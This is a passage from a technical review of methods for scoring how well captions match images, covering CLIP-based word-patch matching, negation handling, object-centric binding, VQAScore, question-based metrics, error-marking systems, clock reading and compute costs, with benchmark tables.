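The control is informative because LABCLIP, which also works on pooled vectors, corrected most colour swaps in artificial scenes. But LABCLIP trained on the same kind of scenes it was tested on, while this network trained only on photographs and their generated counterparts. Pooled vectors may therefore hold binding information in a form that has to be relearned for each kind of picture. *No Hard Negatives Required* similarly aligns short parts of captions with the picture, but only during training, so it adds no computation when the model is used.

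### Matching single words to patches

Matching text against CLIP's own patch vectors takes less compute because it needs no crops. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares every word piece with every patch and averages each word piece's five highest cosines. On its own, this method can match "red" in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" to the cylinder, because nothing ties the word to the cube.

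The method therefore edits the word vectors first. To estimate what "red" adds to an object, it takes nouns similar to "cube", compares each noun's vector with and without "red", and averages the differences. It adds this average to the vector for "cube" and subtracts the corresponding average for "yellow". It also adds the vector for "cube" to the vector for "red", so that "red" matches patches that fit both words. The final score is 0.7 times the score from the edited vectors plus 0.3 times the ordinary cosine.

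| Choosing between a caption and its attribute swap (%) | CLIP | CLIP + ABE | FG-CLIP | FG-CLIP + ABE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 61.9 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 84.5 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 64.9 | 64.9 | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| ABC-6K, swapped colours | 63.2 | 66.3 | 72.3 | 85.5 |

Chance is 50% throughout, and all four columns use ViT-B/16. The gains are small for CLIP and large for FG-CLIP, a version trained to match image regions with phrases. CLIP's loss never compares a patch with a word, so its patches often don't match the right words. For "strawberry", CLIP's map doesn't highlight the strawberry, while FG-CLIP's map highlights some of the relevant patches. The researchers chose the 0.7/0.3 weighting based on test-set results, so the gains may be slightly too high.

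Splitting a caption into phrases also doesn't help much if each phrase is still scored against the whole image. In an example from the same paper, a photograph shows a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car, and CLIP scores "blue vintage car" above "green vintage car" because the scooter is blue.

In *BindCLIP*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested simple word-to-patch scores on a larger CLIP, and every version scored below the ordinary cosine on SugarCrepe. They argue that the best-matching patch shows only that something in the picture fits the word, and both captions can match the same patch without a penalty. Adding such a score to the ordinary cosine raised accuracy by up to 1.8 points. On pairs of captions with equal length, however, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, so the gain had come from preferring shorter captions.

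### "And", "or" and "no"

Some queries use logic to combine the presence or absence of things, such as "umbrella and no person". Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied these queries in *Similarity Is Not Logic* and found that CLIP returns pictures containing both the umbrella and the person. CLIP can detect whether an object is present, and a picture with the object outscores one without it 88% of the time. But it ranks pictures almost identically for "a dog" and "no dog", and the average rank correlation for such pairs across objects is 0.94. When a query names two things, its score behaves like the average of their separate scores, whether the query joins them with "and", "or" or "neither ... nor".

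Their remedy, factored inference, applies the logic outside the model. A language model splits the query into things that should be present and things that should be absent. CLIP scores each one separately, and a formula turns each cosine *s* into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-30\,(s-0.22)}}$$

For something that should be absent, the method uses 1 − *p* instead of *p*. For "and", it combines the numbers with a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. For "or", it uses an average close to the larger number. It then shifts the ordinary cosine similarity according to how far this result differs from a plain average.

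Suppose two pictures each score 0.27 for "umbrella". The first shows a person and scores 0.25 for "person", while the second shows no one and scores 0.18. The first picture then gets 0.82 for the umbrella and 0.29 for the absence of a person, with a harmonic mean of 0.43. The second gets 0.82 and 0.77, with a harmonic mean of 0.79. The correction lowers the first picture's score by 0.049 and raises the second's by 0.041. This difference of 0.09 is large on CLIP's scale and will usually reverse the ranking.

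FACTOR-Bench is their own test of such logic, with a chance level of 50%. CLIP's accuracy on it rose from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best model trained on negation. With SigLIP 2, accuracy reached 90.7%. Ordinary retrieval on COCO stayed the same, because the correction is zero when a query has no logical words.

The method depends on CLIP recognising each object. Accuracy was 90.4% for objects that CLIP detects well and 76.0% for those it detects badly. Alshehri and colleagues tested mostly one or two objects per query and left binding, relations and counting to future work. Detecting whether a dog and a collar are present is not enough to check "a dog without a collar", because another dog in the picture may be wearing one.

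### Which word is wrong?

Matching can also identify the part of a caption that doesn't fit the image. Two 2025 papers do this with CLIP. Both scores are named F-CLIPScore, but their formulas have little in common.

CLIP4DM, by Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, assigns a number to each word. It uses gradients, as Grad-ECLIP does, to estimate how much each word pushes the final cosine up or down. Methods of this kind usually discard negative values. CLIP4DM keeps them, averages over the last three layers of the text encoder, and flags every word whose value *w* falls below a small negative threshold. Its F-CLIPScore is

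$$(1-\cos(x,y))\times\sum_{\text{flagged words}} w .$$

The score is zero if the method flags nothing and becomes more negative as it flags more.

On FOIL, where one noun in the caption is wrong, the word with the lowest value was the wrong one in 73% of captions with ViT-B/32 and 84% with a much larger CLIP. Captions written by captioning models are harder, and even the larger CLIP found a wrong phrase in only 35% of cases. CLIP4DM's F-CLIPScore was slightly worse than plain CLIPScore at judging these captions as a whole.

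CLIP4DM can sometimes explain a low score, but it inherits CLIP's weaknesses and misses most wrong details, especially counts. Nam and colleagues tested it on pictures generated from users' prompts. People had marked the words that each picture got wrong, and CLIP4DM flagged 34% of the wrong nouns, 19% of the wrong adjectives and 8% of the wrong numbers. About half of the nouns and numbers it flagged were wrong.

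Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, use no gradients. Their F-CLIPScore is the average of the CLIPScore of the sentence *s* and the CLIPScores of its *N* nouns *nᵢ*, each scored on its own:

$$\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Averaging the sentence's score with the scores of its phrases targets the half-truth problem, because an added noun with little support in the image lowers the average even if it raises the sentence's own score. Suppose "a dog on a lawn" scores 0.70, "dog" 0.65 and "lawn" 0.60, for an average of 0.65. Adding a skateboard that isn't in the image might raise the sentence's score to 0.72, but if "skateboard" scores 0.45, the average drops to about 0.61.

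OHD-Caps tests whether a model can pick the caption that mentions no invented objects. On its COCO images, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2%, while a CLIP trained for this test reached 84.0%. Oh and Hwang conclude that the image encoder's capacity may not be the main cause of invented objects.

The gain is limited to nouns. "A brown dog" and "a black dog" contain the same noun, and swapping the colours of a car and a dog leaves both nouns unchanged. In these cases only the full sentence's score can differ, and it counts for a third of the total when there are two nouns. This F-CLIPScore therefore shrinks the gap plain CLIPScore had between captions that differ only in colour or in which attribute belongs to which object.

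### What a relation needs

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same two noun phrases. Any method that scores noun phrases separately gives both captions the same total, however well it finds the horse and the grass. Structure-guided inference also scores the full caption, but against a crop, and CLIP still has trouble there telling which noun plays which role. The step that picks the best crop keeps its cosine but discards its position, so the method has no position to check "left of" against. BISCOR-CTRL has no category for spatial relations or actions, so its results don't measure performance on them.

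To score a relation, a scorer has to identify which region each participant occupies, which participant is the subject, and what the relation word requires of the two regions. *ReCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP fails at this even in rendered scenes of a few solid shapes, where its scores depended little on whether a blue sphere was to the left or right of a red cylinder.

OC-CLIP, by Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, gives the score these parts explicitly. A language model turns the caption into a small graph of objects ("red apple", "blue car") and relations ("to the left of"). The object phrases then compete for the picture's patches, so a patch that "red apple" claims is mostly lost to "blue car". Extra queries absorb the patches that the caption doesn't mention. Each phrase ends up with one vector, called a slot,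 built from the patches it won. The score combines the match between each phrase and its slot with a relation score:

$$\cos\big(r,\; f_s(r,S_{\text{subject}})+f_o(r,S_{\text{object}})\big)$$

Here *r* is the vector of the relation phrase, the two *S* are the slots, and *f_s* and *f_o* are small trained networks. Because the two networks differ, the sum depends on which slot is the subject and which is the object. If they were the same, swapping subject and object would leave the sum unchanged, as in the additive scorer.

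The researchers trained OC-CLIP on COCO, Visual Genome and GQA, which has many annotated spatial relations, and fine-tuned an ordinary CLIP on the same data.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, same data | OC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 63.1 | 76.6 |
| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| ARO, relations | 50.1 | 84.3 |
| Spatial relations, COCO pictures | 45.6 | 86.3 |
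| Spatial relations, GQA pictures | 49.1 | 90.0 |

Both models started from the same kind of encoder, ViT-B/16, and saw the same annotated relations, so the large difference on left and right must come from the new scoring and its training. One part of OC-CLIP's loss compares the true graph with a copy in which subject and object are swapped, although the paper presents the model as working without additional hard negatives. In a version with a stronger image encoder, removing that part lowered accuracy on SugarCrepe's relations from 80.5% to 72.8%, but lowered accuracy on attributes only from 89.0% to 87.7%. Attributes thus benefit mainly from the separate slots, while relations also need training on swapped roles.

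These tests are also close to the training data, since ARO and GQA both draw on Visual Genome. Assouel and colleagues expect this version of OC-CLIP to generalise only within the vocabulary of its training captions. They also trained a version from scratch on about 15 million image-text pairs from the web. It beat an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data by 12.7 points on swapped attributes and 12.8 points on ImageNet.

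Slots can lose detail, however. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) connected picture encoders to language models and compared slots with ordinary patch vectors. At locating the object a phrase describes, patches from DINOv2 scored 67.4% with one of the language models, and the best of three slot methods built on the same encoder scored 45.1%. Those methods form their slots without seeing a caption, whereas OC-CLIP forms one for each phrase, so the result is a reason to be cautious about compressing regions into single vectors, but it doesn't test OC-CLIP.

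BindCLIP uses no parser and keeps the encoders frozen. It distributes a fixed amount of weight from the words of two competing captions over the image's patches. Each patch can receive only a limited amount, so matching it with one word leaves less room for the others. The score then depends on which patches the words are matched to, including where those patches are relative to the content the captions share.

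The gains are modest. On ARO, relation accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.2% and attribute accuracy from 61.6% to 63.5%. The stricter measure on What's Up requires a model to choose the right caption for both of two pictures that show the same objects in different arrangements. BindCLIP got 17 of 410 pairs right and CLIP got 4, but choosing at random among the four captions for each picture would get about 26.

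Song and colleagues tested what the matching contributed by erasing which word went with which patch while keeping the weight of each word and each patch. On their development data, accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points on the four spatial types of error, but by at most 2.6 points on replaced objects, replaced attributes, swapped roles and negation. Position therefore matters especially for spatial relations, but knowing it is not enough. BindCLIP also needs both captions at once, so it can choose between two descriptions of a picture but can't score a single caption against a cut-off.

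## What can check a caption better, and at what cost?

BindCLIP can choose between two captions but can't rate one on its own. Other methods can rate a single caption and relate its words to parts of the picture, because they run the picture and caption through one network together. They catch far more swaps and wrong details than CLIPScore, but they have to run a large network separately for every picture-caption pair.

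### Matching models with cross-attention

A matching model keeps all of the picture's patch vectors instead of pooling them into one. The network that processes the caption contains cross-attention layers, which update the vector *h* of each word with a weighted average of the patch vectors *pᵢ*:

$$h' = h+\sum_i \alpha_i\,V p_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,Qh\cdot Kp_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,Qh\cdot Kp_j}}$$

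*Q*, *K* and *V* are learned matrices. The weights αᵢ depend on the word, so "dog" can draw mainly on the patches that show the dog. Information also passes between the words between these layers, so the vector for "red" can represent a red car, and the next layer can compare it with the car's patches. After the last layer, a small classifier gives the probability that the caption matches the image.

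BLIP and X-VLM, which have cross-attention layers, did much better than CLIP on ARO's attribute swaps but stayed near chance at telling left from right. Cross-attention lets a network check binding, but the network still has to learn to do it.

### The probability of "yes"

VQAScore uses a model that can already answer questions about pictures. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the caption into a fixed question, which asks whether the figure shows it, and take the probability that the model answers "Yes":

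$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{picture},\ \text{question containing the caption})$$

The probability of "yes" is more useful than the answer. When the correct answer to a question about a Winoground picture was "no", LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 80% of the time. A model with this bias may answer "yes" for both a true caption and its swap, but the captions can still be ranked if "yes" has a probability of 0.95 for the true one and 0.80 for the swap.

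Lin and colleagues also built their own model for this, CLIP-FlanT5. In LLaVA-1.5, the picture comes before the question and each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the question can't change how the model represents the picture. CLIP-FlanT5 lets the picture and question influence each other. It keeps LLaVA-1.5's CLIP image encoder and training recipe.

Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, ran VQAScore on newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba. The table combines both papers' results on Winoground.

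| Winoground (%) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore, ViT-L/14 | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| VQAScore, LLaVA-1.5 | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| VQAScore, Qwen3.5-27B | 83.2 | 82.8 | 75.5 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

On Winoground, VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B is within ten points of the human score. Its text and image scores are almost equal, unlike those of the largest SigLIP 2 on a similar set of swaps, so it has no strong bias toward one picture regardless of the caption. However, Winoground has been public since 2022, and newer models may have seen some of its items in training.

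The gains extend beyond swaps. Lin and colleagues tagged Winoground's items by skill. CLIP-FlanT5 raised the group score from 13.0% to 59.4% on attributes and from 7.8% to 54.9% on counting.

Ramos and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of how well generated pictures fit their prompts. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts that Lin and colleagues collected, the rank correlation was 0.17 for CLIPScore and 0.70 for VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B. VQAScore did worse with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Its correlation fell to 0.66 and its Winoground group score to 63.2%.

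### One question per detail

A single probability doesn't show which detail is wrong. *TIFA* (2023) turns the text into several multiple-choice questions with expected answers. A question-answering model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match. For "three red apples on a plate", one question might ask how many apples there are. If the picture shows four, the mismatched answer shows that the count is wrong.

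But questions about separate details can miss how the details fit together. "A tree in a shopping cart" and "a shopping cart in a tree" both lead to questions about a tree and a cart, and if no question asks which is inside which, the two captions get the same score, as in a bag of words. Lin and colleagues ran three methods of this kind on CLIP-FlanT5 and got Winoground group scores between 9.8% and 16.0%, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore on the same model.

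How a method writes its questions explains part of this. DSG, for example, breaks the caption into small facts and writes a question for each. Ramos and colleagues found that it wrote identical questions for both captions in 13% of Winoground items. With Qwen3.5-27B, DSG's group score was 44.5%.

Negation causes another problem, because most of these methods treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. For the caption "a kitchen with no people", a question might be "Are there people in the kitchen?", and the right answer for a matching picture is "no". On NegBench, a method that uses the probability of "yes" for each question scored only 19.1%, below the 25% expected by chance.

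Ramos and colleagues' metric, Depict, has the same model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the caption alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

$$a = p_{\text{yes}}^{\text{picture}}\,p_{\text{yes}}^{\text{caption}} + p_{\text{no}}^{\text{picture}}\,p_{\text{no}}^{\text{caption}}$$

Suppose the kitchen is empty and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 from the picture and 0.02 from the caption. A method that counts "yes" as the right answer scores this correct picture at 0.05. Depict scores it at 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. It then averages the scores for all the questions, giving less weight to questions that the caption leaves open, and averages the result with VQAScore.

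Depict reached 86.9% on NegBench, against 84.7% for VQAScore alone. On Winoground it scored 74.5%, one point below VQAScore, so asking about each detail did not help with swaps in short captions. Its correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench was 0.72, slightly above VQAScore's 0.70.

### Mistakes that captioning models make

Most tests of caption scoring use errors that researchers inserted. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) instead uses captions from six captioning models, along with pictures that two image generators made from detailed prompts. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to decide, and the researchers reviewed the results. Of the 89,473 sentences they kept, 82.7% were correct.

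They then had various models score each sentence against its picture and measured the AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50.

| Scorer (AUROC) | All sources | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP | 52.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 72B | 57.0 | 59.4 | 56.7 |
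| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 75.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama-4, 400B | 76.2 | 81.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 72.3 |

The two dual encoders hardly beat guessing, even though TripletCLIP's training included wrong captions. This may be partly because the test compares sentences about different pictures. A dual encoder's score varies between pictures and subjects for reasons unrelated to whether the caption is true, and this variation can hide the small effect of one wrong detail. A data filter with a fixed cut-off has the same problem.

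GPT-5 does much better, at 81.2, but would still raise many false alarms. If its scores for correct and incorrect sentences followed normal distributions with equal spread, a cut-off that caught half of the incorrect sentences would also reject about one in ten correct ones. Correct sentences are almost five times as common, so about half of the rejected sentences would be correct.

A perfect score on this test is probably unattainable because the crowd workers often disagreed about which sentences were wrong. Their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers settled the conflicting cases themselves.

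Errors in these sentences are also harder to detect than those in older tests. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 94.6 on FOIL's wrong objects and 90.8 on Winoground, but 77.2 on AlignBench. Errors by stronger captioning models were harder to detect, probably because such models get the obvious things right.

### Marking the wrong words

Some systems mark the wrong words in a caption and suggest corrections. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) defined six types of error: object, attribute, number, text visible in the picture, relation, and named entity. They collected 6,854 descriptions from twelve models, and 211 annotators marked the wrong words. Objects made up 41.6% of the errors, attributes 31.1%, numbers 10.5%, relations 9.1%, named entities 4.6% and text 3.2%. A wrong brand could count as a text error if the name is printed in the picture, or otherwise as a named-entity error.

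ZINA uses two copies of the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, trained further for the task. The first lists the words it classifies as wrong, with the type of each error. A program then marks those words in the caption, and the second copy checks each mark and proposes a replacement. Because the program copies the caption, the first copy can't change the rest of it.

F1 combines the share of marked words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the system marks. ZINA's F1 score was 45.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o's was 29.4. Wada and colleagues report that ZINA still misses many errors.

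Even these figures overstate how well the models check a caption against a picture, because every system also received a long human-written description of the picture. If the caption says "three cats" and the description says "two cats", a model can find the error by comparing the two texts. GPT-4o scored 27.0 without the picture, only 2.4 points lower than with it.

AlignBench includes a version of this task without the human description. Saito and colleagues gave models a sentence, told them it contained an error and asked them to mark the error. Only 24.2% of the passages marked by the best model, Llama-4 with 400 billion parameters, overlapped enough with the annotators' marks.

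Wada and colleagues don't report F1 separately for numbers, or for text and named entities. The supplement to the CVPR 2026 version of *ZINA* gives F1 by type on another dataset, HalLoc, on a scale from 0 to 1. ZINA scored 0.92 for scenes, 0.82 for objects, 0.71 for attributes and 0.64 for relationships.

Their results also show how little CLIPScore responds to corrections. They scored each system's corrected captions with a version of CLIPScore that compares them with both the picture and the human description. LLaVA-1.5-7B found almost none of the errors, with an F1 of 0.8 out of 100, yet its captions scored 64.0, compared with 66.1 for ZINA's.

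### Likely answers and visible ones

A model that has learned what usually appears in pictures and sentences can rely on that knowledge instead of checking the caption against the image. Saito and colleagues found that scoring models gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct. The models received each sentence alone, without its position. Captions often begin with a general summary, and the models may give higher scores to sentences of that kind.

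Models were also worse at finding errors in their own captions. The smaller Llama-4 had an AUROC of 80.7 on ShareGPT's captions but only 59.9 on its own. Llama-4's captions are somewhat harder for other models too, but GPT-5-mini's AUROC dropped only from 81.5 to 73.0. Saito and colleagues call this self-preference. Another possible cause is that a model repeats its own misperceptions when it checks the caption.

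Familiar pictures can have a similar effect. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests this with 45,400 pairs of generated pictures. One prompt describes an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, and the wrong one shows a cat and the wrong number of branches. Vector-based scores, question-answering scores and multimodal models used as judges all frequently rated the familiar wrong picture higher, while people did so less often. The test compares pictures for the same prompt, so it doesn't show how often a judge would accept a false caption for a given picture.

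Depict has a similar problem because the same model gives both answers. Suppose a picture shows a blue stop sign and the caption mentions only "a stop sign". If a question asks whether the sign is red, the model may answer "yes" for both the picture and the caption because stop signs are usually red, and Depict would count that as agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer, which would require running two models.

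### Does a CLIP encoder pass on its blind spots?

VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 gets its picture information from a CLIP image encoder, so it can't use any detail missing from CLIP's patch vectors. Saito and colleagues mention an earlier test of this problem, MMVP (Tong and colleagues, 2024), which consists of questions for multimodal models about pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP represents almost identically.

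Much of what CLIP's score misses is still present in the patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5, which receives those vectors, can tell left from right where CLIP's score is at chance. The Winoground results are consistent with this. LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5 use the same image encoder, and changing only the language model, from LLaVA-1.5's to CLIP-FlanT5's, raised the group score from 29.8% to 46.0%.

Removing the separate image encoder doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ramos and colleagues tested eleven models, including a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 that has no vision encoder. That model did worst on every benchmark. Its group score on Winoground with VQAScore was 19.8%, compared with 33.5% for a smaller Gemma 4 with an encoder. One model isn't enough to tell whether the missing encoder was the cause.

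### Counts and clocks

Counting remains harder than recognising colours and other attributes. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison, VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B correlated with human ratings at 0.70 on attribute prompts and 0.60 on counting prompts. Depict raised these to 0.73 and 0.63. Saito and colleagues also found that their scoring models were worst at detecting wrong numbers and wrong directions, such as which way a person faces.

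Vision-language models are particularly weak at reading clock faces. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock shows. It suggests the cause is advertising, where clocks usually show that time because it looks good. If a model with this bias were used to check captions, it would probably accept "ten past ten" for many clocks and might reject the right time.

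More recent work still doesn't rely on multimodal models alone to read clocks. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time. They checked the results with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chosen for their performance on a clock-reading benchmark. They also used a dedicated clock-reading network and three human readers, because multimodal models are unreliable on precise geometry.

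A clock counted as correct if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand. The share of clocks judged correct ranged from 63% to 78%, depending on the reader. This 15-point spread doesn't directly measure reading errors, because the people read only a subset and a badly drawn clock can be ambiguous, but a caption checker would need more reliable readings.

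Güzelant and colleagues also had to stop their generator from drawing clock hands at the right two angles but with the hour and minute hands swapped. At three o'clock, the hour hand points to 3 and the minute hand to 12. If they are swapped, the clock shows roughly a quarter past twelve. A judge that recognises both directions but confuses the hands would make a binding error, as CLIP does with swapped colours.

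### The cost of a million pictures and a thousand captions

To compare each of a million pictures with each of a thousand captions, a dual encoder needs 1,001,000 runs, one for each picture and one for each caption, and then a billion inner products, which take little compute. A joint model needs a billion runs, because its result for a picture depends on the caption.

Hessel and colleagues reported that CLIP scored 4,000 pairs a minute on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, it would score a million pairs in a little over four hours and a billion in about 174 days. Ramos and colleagues measured VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B at 0.099 seconds a pair on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre card, which would take more than three years to score a billion pairs. Depict took 0.492 seconds a pair, or nearly 16 years for a billion, although storing each caption's questions for reuse would shorten this.

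The difference is much smaller when each picture has only one caption. Checking a million such pairs with VQAScore would take 27.5 hours on the same card.

Search systems therefore usually rank all the pictures for each caption with the fast dual encoder, then check only the top-ranked ones with the slower joint model. Keeping the best 100 pictures for each of the thousand captions leaves 100,000 pairs, which VQAScore could check in under three hours.

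The slow check can't recover a picture that the first pass has dropped. In Diwan and colleagues' test on Winoground, CLIP left the right picture out of its top ten for 19% of captions, so even a perfect check of those ten would fail on these captions. A longer shortlist loses fewer pictures but takes longer to check.

### Which method catches which mistake?

The table summarises the evidence for each kind of mistake. The entry on times for question-by-question checks is an inference, because these checks depend on the same kind of model to read the clock.

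| Mistake | CLIPScore | VQAScore with a current model | One question per detail | Marking the wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Usually | Usually | Usually | Better than attributes and relationships |
| Swap | No better than chance | Mostly | Only if a question covers the arrangement | No separate result |
| Wrong colour | Unreliable, especially if the colour appears elsewhere | Mostly | Mostly | Less well than objects |
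| Wrong count | Poorly | Better, but a weak point | Slightly better than VQAScore | No separate result |
| Wrong time | No direct test on clocks | Unreliable on clock faces | Probably unreliable on clock faces | No error type of its own |
| Wrong brand | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test | No separate result |
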